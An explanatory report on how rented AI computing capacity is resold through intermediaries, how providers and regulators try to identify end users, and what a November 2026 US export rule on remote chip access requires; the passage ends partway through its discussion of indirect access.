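# Detecting the resale of computing capacity through intermediaries to anonymous customers

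## How computing capacity is rented, resold and divided

Undisclosed resale of computing capacity occurs when a customer rents AI chips, or access to an AI model, and lets someone the provider does not know about use them. Computing capacity, or compute, is the processing power used to train or run AI models. The industry measures it in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. The chips are AI accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very many simple calculations in parallel. A large model needs thousands of them working together, and many of the organisations that build such models rent the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to economies of scale and the large upfront cost of a data centre.

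Infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which most people call the cloud, is the rental of remote access to servers, storage and networks. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google Cloud held about two thirds of the world market, which was worth roughly $180 billion at the time. There are now also many smaller firms, often called neoclouds, whose main business is buying GPUs and renting them out.

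Resale of computing capacity involves four roles. The provider operates the chips or hosts the model, and rents out access. The tenant is the account holder to whom the provider has assigned a machine or part of one. An intermediary, such as a reseller, broker, marketplace or proxy service, obtains capacity from a provider and passes it to someone else. The end user is the person or organisation whose work runs on the chips. In the simplest rental, the tenant is also the end user, and there is no intermediary.

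### One chip and its contracts

An accelerator sits in a server with several others, along with ordinary processors, storage and network links. The owner buys the server from a hardware maker, and this sale is the last time a physical object changes hands. The owner may run the data centre itself or lease the server to a cloud company. Whichever of them operates the chip and rents out access is the provider.

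A provider can rent out a whole server. In this "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software, while the provider controls the network, as Heim and colleagues explain. CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out GPUs, supplies OpenAI with a bare metal environment under a *Master Services Agreement*. Alternatively, the provider can run a hypervisor, which is software that presents one physical server as several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and keeps its code and data separate from the others.

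A container bundles a program with the files it needs and usually shares an operating system with other containers on the same machine, which makes it lighter than a virtual machine. CoreWeave's customers reach its GPUs through Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, according to notes by the researcher Glenn Lockwood. A provider can also sell a partition, which is a share of one chip or server. It creates partitions by dividing the hardware, by virtualisation or by time-sharing.

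At the far end of the range, the customer buys access to a hosted model instead of a machine. A company runs the model on the chips, takes in customers' text, returns the model's output and charges by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer cannot decide what the hardware does. The distinction matters less for resale, because an intermediary can pass on access to a hosted model as easily as access to a server, and sometimes more easily, since it only has to forward text.

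Anyone who rents capacity in one of these forms can usually repackage it as a smaller one. A reseller with a bare metal server can divide it into virtual machines, a tenant of one of those machines can run containers on it, and a container can run a model whose output is sold by the token. Access to a model's output, however, does not give a customer control of a server. The customers who can divide capacity most freely are therefore also the ones whose software the provider is least involved in running.

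The table follows the accelerator through a made-up but ordinary chain, in which a reseller rents a server and a software company rents part of it from the reseller to run a chatbot.

| Sale | What the buyer receives | Parties to the contract | Who has the payment record | Who controls the login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware maker to provider | The server itself | Maker and provider | Maker | No login; the provider has the machine |
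| Provider to reseller | The whole server for a year | Provider and reseller | Provider | Reseller, through its account with the provider |
| Reseller to software company | A virtual machine with one of the chips, by the hour | Reseller and software company | Reseller | Software company, with credentials from the reseller |
| Software company to end user | Model output, by the token | Software company and end user | Software company or its payment processor | End user, with an access key from the software company |

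The provider in this chain has one customer, one stream of payments and one account. It knows a good deal about the reseller and may know nothing about the two parties below it. Heim and colleagues surveyed the records that large and small providers keep, and found that they commonly include names, billing addresses, card details, device identifiers and the internet addresses from which customers connect. Customers can falsify much of this, but would find it very hard or impossible to alter billing data on the type of hardware and the hours of use. Providers do not normally inspect the code and data inside a workload. A provider can therefore usually state accurately how much capacity an account consumed, but much less accurately who consumed it.

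Resale chains vary in length. Lockwood lists Microsoft as CoreWeave's largest customer, with a reported commitment of $10 billion between 2023 and 2030, so one cloud company may stand between another and the eventual user. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, buys Nvidia's chips and rents out computing power at several sites in south-east Asia. Its clients include major Chinese technology firms such as Alibaba, according to ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). Such firms can grow very fast. Megaspeed's revenue rose from zero in 2023 to $294 million in 2024, and its assets from $33 million to $3 billion, according to company filings summarised in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026).

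### Ordinary resale and what the contracts allow

Most of the trade in resold capacity is open and lawful. Authorised resellers buy from a provider under a special agreement and add billing, support or local-language service. Managed-service firms run clients' cloud systems, often by logging in to the clients' own accounts. Marketplaces connect sellers with buyers; AWS operates one and publishes terms for sellers. Many software companies also rent servers to serve their own customers, who generally don't know or care who owns the chips.

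The AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026), last updated in June, forbids customers and their end users to resell AWS services. Login credentials are for the customer's internal use, and the customer may not sell or transfer them, although it may give a private key to agents and subcontractors who work on its behalf. A customer may still have end users, because the agreement allows it to sell something that runs on AWS, though not the service itself. The customer is responsible for what its end users do and must cut off any it finds breaking the rules.

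Under the terms of the AWS partner programme, admission does not authorise a company to resell AWS services, which requires a separate arrangement. Under programme terms from AWS (2021), authorised distributors can arrange for end customers to hold their own accounts under their own terms with AWS, which gives AWS a direct relationship with those customers. Under another set of licence terms, the customer uses the services only as a sublicensee of the reseller. AWS's contractual link to the customer then runs through the reseller, and what AWS learns about that customer may depend on what the reseller reports.

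CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) similarly forbid customers to rent, lease, distribute or otherwise transfer the rights they receive, but leave room for a partner or reseller programme. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, the owner of Facebook, is more flexible. The agreement, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator, lets Meta rent out or transfer the service if CoreWeave approves in writing beforehand. Its definition of an end user includes any individual who uses the service on Meta's behalf or through Meta's account or passwords, and Meta is responsible for all of them.

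These clauses settle who is liable. None of them requires a customer to give the provider a list of its end users, and such a list would make little sense for a software company with millions of users. NVIDIA's terms for DGX Cloud, its own rental service, limit access by purpose. The customer's staff may use the service, and outsiders may access certain parts of it in order to use the customer's product. This works well for a product such as a translation tool, but less well for a thin wrapper, such as a web page that forwards every request to a rented model or gives each visitor a remote machine, because selling such a product differs from selling capacity mostly in how it is described.

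Whether resale is allowed is a separate question from whether the provider knows the end user. An authorised reseller may keep its client list from the provider, and a customer may tell its provider that it sublets capacity in breach of its contract. For the purposes of detection, undisclosed resale means that rented capacity has gone to an end user the provider has not been told about. This may or may not breach a contract or break a law.

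### Why providers and governments want to know the end user

Much of the current pressure comes from export controls. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, but for years it was unclear whether those companies could rent the same chips elsewhere. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres were then built in neighbouring countries to serve Chinese demand. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this business as apparently lawful, at least as the US government then enforced the law, and sharply criticises the agency's later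 position that its 2023 rule had prohibited the practice all along.

In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that directly addresses remote access. The rule covers access that a data centre provides to Chinese-headquartered companies, directly or through an intermediary, above a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre that knows only its direct customer can no longer be sure whether the rule covers the access it provides.

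Sanctions and bans on particular customers raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. CoreWeave requires customers to declare that they are not in a sanctioned country or on a US list of prohibited parties, and not to transfer its services, even indirectly, in breach of those laws. Companies also keep their own lists. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, after US investigators had asked for records of direct and indirect sales. The Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, and AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the US accuses it of diverting advanced chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and the US authorities disclosed no charges when they confirmed their investigation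 a week before the blacklisting. An inspector can check for this kind of diversion by counting machines, because it moves the hardware, but a count cannot show whether a banned company is renting chips that stay in place through someone else's account.

Misuse is an older worry. Allison and Triolo trace US interest in "know your customer" (KYC) checks for the cloud to hacking campaigns that ran on American infrastructure. These checks establish who a customer is and what it intends to do. President Trump ordered KYC rules in January 2021, shortly after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia had entered government networks. The concern later widened to people who might rent chips to train a model for writing malicious code. If an attack does come from a rented machine, investigators will start with the account holder, and they will be unable to trace the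 attacker past an intermediary that kept no records.

Providers also have a commercial interest in detecting resale. CoreWeave bills most services monthly in arrears, and AWS also bills monthly, though it may bill sooner if it suspects fraud or non-payment. An intermediary can collect money from its own customers for weeks and then default. The provider then has a claim against the intermediary but usually has no contract with the people who used the chips.

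### What detection has to establish

A provider that suspects resale needs to find out whether the customer is passing capacity on, to whom, and whether the person who pays for the account consented.

Evidence on whether a customer is passing on capacity comes mostly from the provider's own systems, such as how a machine has been divided, the pattern of logins, or a mixture of jobs that a single organisation would be unlikely to run. These signs are ambiguous because a contractor logging in from another country, or a subsidiary with its own engineers, looks much like a subtenant. The CoreWeave contract counts Meta's affiliates as part of the customer, so it would be proper for them to have separate teams doing unrelated work.

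A provider can sometimes infer an end user's country or industry from network traffic. The end user's name is harder to get because the intermediary usually holds the contract, payment record and login that would reveal it. The provider generally has to ask the intermediary for the name or find an outside record that links the intermediary to the end user.

Resale differs from theft in that the account holder consents to it. Someone who steals a password can also sell access to the account, and on the provider's machines this may look identical to subletting by a paying customer. Contracts do little to distinguish the two cases. AWS holds the account holder responsible for activity on the account, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaching the agreement, and CoreWeave's terms are similar. The provider should still respond to the two cases differently. A victim of theft needs a warning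 and new credentials, and will normally help to find the intruder. An intermediary that deliberately sold access has reason to conceal its buyers, and a warning gives it time to do so.

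## Identifying the customer behind an intermediary

A provider can begin to identify who is using its chips by checking company registrations, ownership records and the intermediary's own customer files. Banks have long checked customers this way, and proposals for cloud providers are based on the same procedure. The provider starts with the company that signed the contract, finds out who owns it, and then tries to do the same for that company's customers.

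### Checking identity step by step

The provider first establishes that its direct customer exists and is who it claims to be. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists records the provider could request, including proof of incorporation, the registered address, a tax number, the articles of association and the names of directors and senior managers. Egan and Heim expect most customers to have these documents ready, since their banks ask for the same information. The provider compares the records with government registers and lists of sanctioned parties. This should expose an invented company, but it is much less likely to expose a shell company, which has a genuine registration number and address but no business of its own.

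The provider then asks for the customer's beneficial owners. Under the US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim cite, these are the individuals who exercise substantial control over a company or who own or control at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. The record for each person includes any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an identity document. If a shareholder is itself a company, the provider has to look up that company's owners, and so on until it reaches people. Multiplying ownership percentages can understate a person's control. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the customer. Her share of the customer is 24% (0.6 × 0.4), just below the threshold, but she controls the holding company and therefore its whole 40% stake.

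Ownership tracing fails when the people in the records are nominees, who hold shares or directorships on someone else's behalf, often under a private agreement that no register contains. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US duty to report beneficial owners, which began in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from that duty. A provider can still ask an American customer who owns it, but can no longer assume the customer has already reported its owners to the government.

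To detect resale, the provider can ask the customer what it will use the chips for and whether anyone outside the company will have access, and write the answers into the contract. It can also look at the customer's advertising, since a company that publishes hourly prices for GPUs is plainly a reseller, even if its order form says otherwise. Egan and Heim propose that providers obtain a broad description of the purpose and, where relevant, investigate "sublessors of the compute". They also suggest, in a footnote, that a government could search the dark web for offers of undisclosed resale. These measures do little against a customer that lies and sells privately, and an honest customer may not know how to answer if its product is somewhere between software and rented capacity.

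If the customer is an intermediary that resells capacity, the provider needs the same facts about the end customers. The intermediary can send the provider its customer files or keep them and produce them on request, or each end customer can open an account with the provider directly, as some AWS distributors arrange. Direct accounts give the provider the best evidence because it can check the documents itself instead of relying on the intermediary's work. Some intermediaries never collected the names. Others understandably treat the list as a trade secret, since the provider could use it to win those customers for itself. A dishonest intermediary can leave an important name off the list, and the provider has no contract with that end customer that would reveal the omission.

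Each further reseller repeats the problem, and the whole record goes out of date. Egan and Heim therefore propose that providers keep monitoring for changes, such as a contract that grows beyond the project the customer described, or usage that looks like training when the customer said it would run a finished model. A change of ownership should also prompt a new check, though the provider may learn of it only if the contract requires the customer to report it. Subletting is harder to track than ownership because a reseller can give a new user a login within minutes, long before any periodic review.

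### Egan and Heim's proposal

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the US government require this kind of checking. Their scheme covers compute providers, defined as any entity that gives others access to computing power and infrastructure. Most of these are cloud companies. They allow for adding hardware suppliers and companies that use their own chips, though this would probably need new authority from the president. A reseller also fits the definition, so an American reseller with large enough customers would have to check them itself. The US rules would not bind a foreign reseller, which would have to check its customers only if other countries adopted similar rules or its provider required it by contract.

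The full checks would apply only to very large users. Egan and Heim set the threshold in total arithmetic operations, because a provider can calculate this total from its billing records. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023, and revising the figure as training methods changed. The provider would warn a customer at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off access if the customer reached it without completing the identity checks.

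Two months later, the same researchers supported the threshold of 10²⁶ operations that President Biden had set in an executive order that October. They did so in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to BIS. Their estimate of the computing resources needed to reach the threshold assumes Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format they assume, so at 40% it would perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. Dividing 10²⁶ by that figure gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, this would cost about $350 million, and finishing in 60 days would take about 48,000 chips.

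A provider would probably notice an order of that size. Egan and Heim point out that even access to more than 512 AI chips usually required negotiation with the provider at the time. The threshold suits their main concern, a developer training a frontier model, better than it suits resale. A large reseller could cross it even if all its customers were small. A single end user could also rent from several resellers and stay below it with each. Egan and Heim call this "structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit, and suggest that providers share information to detect it.

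Egan and Heim also acknowledge that a provider can collect a statement of what a customer plans to do but will find it difficult to verify. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to inspect a customer's data. Training a large model and running one for many users both take a great deal of computing power, so the size of the bill doesn't show which the customer is doing. Egan and Heim propose looking instead at the type of cluster, the way its chips are networked and the number of chip-hours. These can help show what sort of work is going on but not whose work it is, which matters more for detecting resale.

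The United States has adopted only parts of the idea. In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers run "customer identification programs", which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described as detailed procedures for identifying and reporting foreign customers. The proposal had not become law by March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy. President Trump had revoked Biden's order that January. The BIS rule of November 2026 instead regulates the sale of chips. It requires exporters to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether Chinese companies indirectly own its customers, according to National Law Review. If the data centre withholds the information, the law presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce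 Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

### The banking precedent

Banks have long dealt with hidden customers of their customers. A bank without a branch in a foreign country usually holds an account with a bank there and sends its clients' payments through that account. The bank that provides the account is the correspondent, and the bank that uses it is the respondent. Sometimes the respondent lets other banks send payments through the same account. This arrangement, called a nested relationship, allows those banks' clients to move money through a correspondent that may never have heard of their bank.

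The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. Under its 2016 guidance on correspondent banking, a bank that provides services to another bank (the respondent) has to understand the respondent's business, look into its reputation and supervision, and assess its controls against money laundering. It does not have to check every one of the respondent's customers. It also monitors the payments and, when one looks suspicious, asks the respondent for details, which may include details of the customer who sent it. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, publishes a questionnaire for respondents that includes questions about whether they provide accounts to other banks and how they identify nested relationships.

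FATF has a stricter standard for payable-through accounts, which the respondent's customers can operate directly. The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can supply the information on request.

The distinction applies quite well to compute. A subtenant with a login to a rented machine resembles the holder of a payable-through account, because the subtenant controls the capacity directly. A person using a chatbot is more like an ordinary client of the respondent, since the software company decides what runs on the chips. A provider could therefore require resellers to check everyone who gets control of a machine, and to provide those records when asked, without demanding the names of chatbot users. The exporter's duty in the 2026 rule has a similar form, although National Law Review describes it more bluntly as requiring chip sellers to know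 their customer's customer.

Correspondent banks have an easier task in other respects. FATF standards require an international transfer to carry information about the sender and the recipient, so a correspondent can check the names in the payment message against a sanctions list. A computing job carries no such message, and the provider sees an account, network addresses and the load on its machines. Respondent banks also need licences and have supervisors, and FATF forbids correspondent accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence and no link to a supervised financial group. Almost anyone can set up as a GPU reseller, and a reseller that gives false answers does not risk losing a banking licence.

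A provider delivers computing capacity hour by hour and can stop at any time, whereas a correspondent bank that discovers a suspicious transfer afterwards may be unable to recover the money. Egan and Heim emphasize this ability to stop when they compare cloud access with the sale of chips, which the seller can't recall. To use it, the provider has to identify the subtenant while the work is still running. A provider that does so after a three-month training run has ended is too late to stop the run and has only a record of it.

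The history of American banking also suggests that rules are easier to write than to enforce. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, and so did evasion by customers. Governments now also exchange information about suspicious transactions through a network of 166 national financial intelligence units. Egan and Heim found no comparable institutions for policing cloud access.

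### An anonymous marketplace in 2024

The procedure works only if somebody in the chain has collected the customer's name. That might not be the case when customers rent through brokers or "decentralised" platforms, which pool GPUs from many owners. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reporter Raffaele Huang, in an article carried by Mint, reported that Chinese AI developers were renting chips abroad in both ways.

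One of the sellers was Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner who had persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with Nvidia H100 chips. In June his company installed more than 300 of these servers in a data centre in Brisbane. The buyer and seller on such a platform agree on a "smart contract", whose terms are recorded in a public digital ledger. The ledger shows each party only as a string of letters and numbers, and the buyer pays in cryptocurrency. Aw told the newspaper that even he might not know who the buyer was. He and others said that Chinese companies often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

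An investigator would find a complete record of this contract and its payments but no legal person to look up, so the procedure would still fail at the first step. The Singapore subsidiaries, by contrast, are real, registered companies, so the provider has to trace their ownership to discover the Chinese parent. Aw, who was planning another cluster for such a subsidiary, did not consider the parent legally relevant: "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies." Before the rule of November 2026, lawyers familiar with US sanctions told the paper that the participants were breaking no laws.

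The customer was less anonymous than the contract suggests. Three weeks after the Brisbane servers arrived, they began work for a company in Beijing, so someone involved knew at least that about the user. Ordinary decentralised networks could not train the largest models, because their scattered chips exchanged data too slowly. Sellers such as Aw were therefore building larger clusters in one place, often for a particular customer. A seller can hardly design a cluster around a customer's needs without dealing with that customer's engineers or an agent. Even if the contract names nobody, large-scale training may therefore leave evidence that a small anonymous rental does not, such as emails, technical specifications and records of sales meetings.

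The Brisbane cluster also suggests what a high threshold would miss. If each server held eight H100s, the usual number, 300 servers would contain 2,400 chips. On Heim and Egan's assumptions, these would take more than three years, running continuously, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan suggest that the government also collect figures on smaller users by region. Those figures might have revealed a rise in Chinese demand, but only at American providers, and they would not have identified this buyer.

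Joseph Tse, another of Huang's interviewees, had worked for a Shanghai AI start-up that was blocked by an identity check from renting capacity from AWS. The start-up turned to a decentralised service, which arranged more than 400 H100 servers in a California data centre. AWS's refusal therefore did not stop the company from obtaining a large number of American-hosted chips from a seller with a different policy. One such platform, io.net, had more than 40,000 chips in its network and advertised that it imposed no know-your-customer checks. Tse said he thought flaws in the decentralised service's blockchain system might allow someone to steal code and data, and that it would be hard to hold anyone responsible.

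### The Megaspeed contracts

Megaspeed, the Singapore company described earlier, is almost the opposite case, because its internal papers name many companies. Reuters reviewed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 and published its findings on 1 December 2026 in two articles, republished as AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The entries total US$13.3 billion; the larger figure in AsiaOne's headline is in Singapore dollars.

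The total includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure revenue or the value of the chips that Megaspeed rented out. Reuters could not establish which of the deals the parties carried out.

The largest customer entries concern Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The records for March 2025 show a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and another entry of $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement that runs to March 2028. Another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, added 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second). Monthly service agreements in late 2024 were worth about $14 million to $16 million each.

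The same records also show Megaspeed's purchases. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered servers from Aivres Systems, a Californian manufacturer with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023. One $547 million order was for 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips. The Apex entries include a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. The matching number suggests that Megaspeed bought those servers to supply Alibaba's subsidiary, although Reuters does not draw that connection and the match could be a coincidence. If the two entries refer to the same machines, they are an example of how the total can count one project twice.

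These papers name the supplier, the purchasing subsidiary, the customer and the customer's parent, so an auditor who had them could trace Apex to Alibaba in one step. Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries also signed about $300 million of cloud-service agreements with each other, so a provider that dealt with one of them might see only an affiliate as that subsidiary's customer. Beyond the contract with Apex, the documents do not disclose the end users, establish whether Chinese companies used the capacity remotely, or show any hardware reaching China. Because Alibaba rents out cloud services, its own researchers or its customers could have used the chips. Nobody may have used them if a given contract was never fulfilled.

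Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex together. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the company never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Nvidia says it follows the export rules, is cooperating with congressional investigations, and does not plan to sell to Aivres. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered Reuters' requests for comment.

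Earlier argument about Megaspeed was partly about whether the company itself had connections to China. Tom's Hardware, reporting on a New York Times investigation of roughly $2 billion in purchases, noted that Nvidia denied it had any. Even if that was true, the contracts show that Alibaba's subsidiary was among Megaspeed's customers, which a check of only its owners and directors would have missed.

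A provider may know who its customer is even if public documents don't name them. Datasection, a Japanese company that runs AI data centres, refers publicly only to a "large customer". ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian-language article, relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the customer was the Chinese company Tencent and that a Tokyo firm called NowNaw acted as intermediary. Datasection declined to comment on the probable deal, and the participants said they complied with the law. If the sources are right, the contract might name only NowNaw even though Datasection knew it was serving Tencent, which would make the resale confidential but not undisclosed.

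### Privacy, cost and small customers

Cloud companies opposed the 2024 proposal, arguing that it would not prevent abuse and could damage their competitiveness and their customers' trust, which depends in large part on privacy. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses identity papers and billing data, so the provider never needs to see a customer's code, training data or model. This is a good answer to the fear that providers would inspect workloads, but it does less for resellers, whose customer lists are valuable in themselves, and for individual owners, whose home addresses and identity numbers would end up in more databases. Providers could reduce that exposure by leaving the files with the reseller until they have a reason to ask for them, as banks can do, but they would then have to rely on the reseller's honesty for longer.

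Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $56.7 billion in the United States and Canada in 2022. They expect their own scheme to be less of a burden, because banks must deal with every customer and every transaction above $10,000, whereas only a handful of AI developers would come near 10²⁶ operations, and those companies can afford the paperwork. This argument holds for the scheme they designed, but a scheme aimed at resale would probably need a much lower threshold, because resellers divide capacity into small pieces. Each reduction in the threshold would increase the number of files and the cost, so their conclusion about cost can't simply be carried over.

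A low threshold for detailed checks would hurt small customers most. A student who wants one GPU for an evening will not send a company registration and wait several days for approval, and the promise of access in 90 seconds was part of io.net's appeal. Egan and Heim suggest two tiers, with light identity checks for everyone and full investigation of owners and purpose only for the largest users. They expect few customers to fall near the boundary, since most use either very little computing power or an enormous amount. Resellers are hard to assign to a tier, because one account can contain hundreds of small users or a single large one. A provider could require the fuller check for all resellers, whatever the size of the order, and keep other small customers in the lighter tier.

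Tse's experience supports the companies' claim that strict providers will lose customers to lax ones. Egan and Heim acknowledge the risk and say that other countries need to adopt similar rules, with access to American chips as a possible incentive. Until they do, a user blocked by one provider's check may still be able to get computing power from another.

Heim and Egan accept that providers usually already investigate anyone who places a very large order. But they warn that companies may do only what the letter of the law requires, and they want reports in a consistent form that the government can use. A provider's checks before a large contract are also meant mainly to confirm that it will be paid, and a reseller whose customer has put down a $2 billion deposit can satisfy the provider of this without identifying who will use the chips.

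## What export and cloud rules require providers to know

Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States and the companies that sell them chips have had a legal reason under US export law to find out who uses rented capacity. The new duties come from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security interim final rule, which is a rule that takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

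The rule extends an older restriction on sales. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. BIS confirmed this in guidance issued on 31 May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS had been less strict about rentals. In May 2025 it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trains models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A red flag is a sign of a possible violation that a seller must resolve before going ahead. The warning concerned particular uses and did not limit how much capacity a Chinese company could rent.

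### The new licence requirement

The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of commercial goods with possible military uses. It applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. That person needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP).

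A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. No licence exceptions are available, and BIS decides each application on its merits.

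The requirement can also apply to chips that arrived lawfully years ago. If a data centre later starts providing covered companies with more than the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule binds whoever possesses the equipment, including a company that took no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell recipients about this condition.

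A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will rent the chips. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS monthly. Unlike section 744.24, which covers use by remote customers, this part addresses the risk that someone will move the hardware.

### Counting to 12 million

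TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. It is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operand. A multiply-accumulate (a multiplication followed by an addition) counts as two operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the total for a group of chips.

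National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold applies to the capacity a data centre provides to covered companies, so a very large data centre can rent a few hundred chips to a Chinese firm and stay below it. TPP also measures speed without accounting for time, so a company that rents 758 H100s for a week has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year.

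The figure is low compared with earlier proposals. The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era framework that BIS never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have allowed a customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence. American customer checks were once supposed to begin at 10²⁶ operations, which would take 758 H100s more than ten years of continuous running on Heim and Egan's assumptions.

Suppose a covered company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, slightly more than half the 12 million threshold, and together they provide 12,665,600. The company's access therefore exceeds the threshold only if the sites count as linked data centres. Even then, overcounting by 43 chips would change the answer, since 757 H100s provide slightly less than 12 million TPP.

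Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer summarises linked data centres as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Katten gives the same list with "or" in place of "and". The difference would matter for two sites that only back up each other's data, because they replicate data but do not share work. Almost any two data centres can exchange data over the internet, so an operator has to look at how the sites work together and record its reasoning.

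The calculation is harder when two covered companies use the same site. If two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s there, each has access to 6,332,800 TPP, but the site provides them with 12,665,600 in total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds the rule unclear on whether to add the two amounts. The rule's summary refers to "companies" and its preamble to "an entity", so the official wording doesn't settle the question. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will add the amounts.

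Partitioned chips raise a similar difficulty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes aggregate TPP as the sum of the TPP values of the chips in a group, which leaves open how to count a share of a chip. Suppose a covered company rents half of each of 1,000 H100s. Counting every chip it can use gives 15,832,000 TPP, but counting only its share gives 7,916,000. The same question arises if it rents each whole chip for 12 hours a day. A reseller that divides servers among many customers could therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on the counting method.

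Both methods also require correct customer records. If a covered company rents 400 of its 800 chips directly and the other 400 through an undisclosed reseller, the operator's records will show a covered company well below the threshold and an apparently unrelated customer.

### When the customer is an intermediary

Section 744.24 also covers indirect access. The preamble gives three examples involving a customer that is not itself a covered company, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report. The customer may be training a model for a covered company, participating in such training or merely providing a model to one. (The rule calls these "Super Intelligence" models, the term that a recent executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence".)

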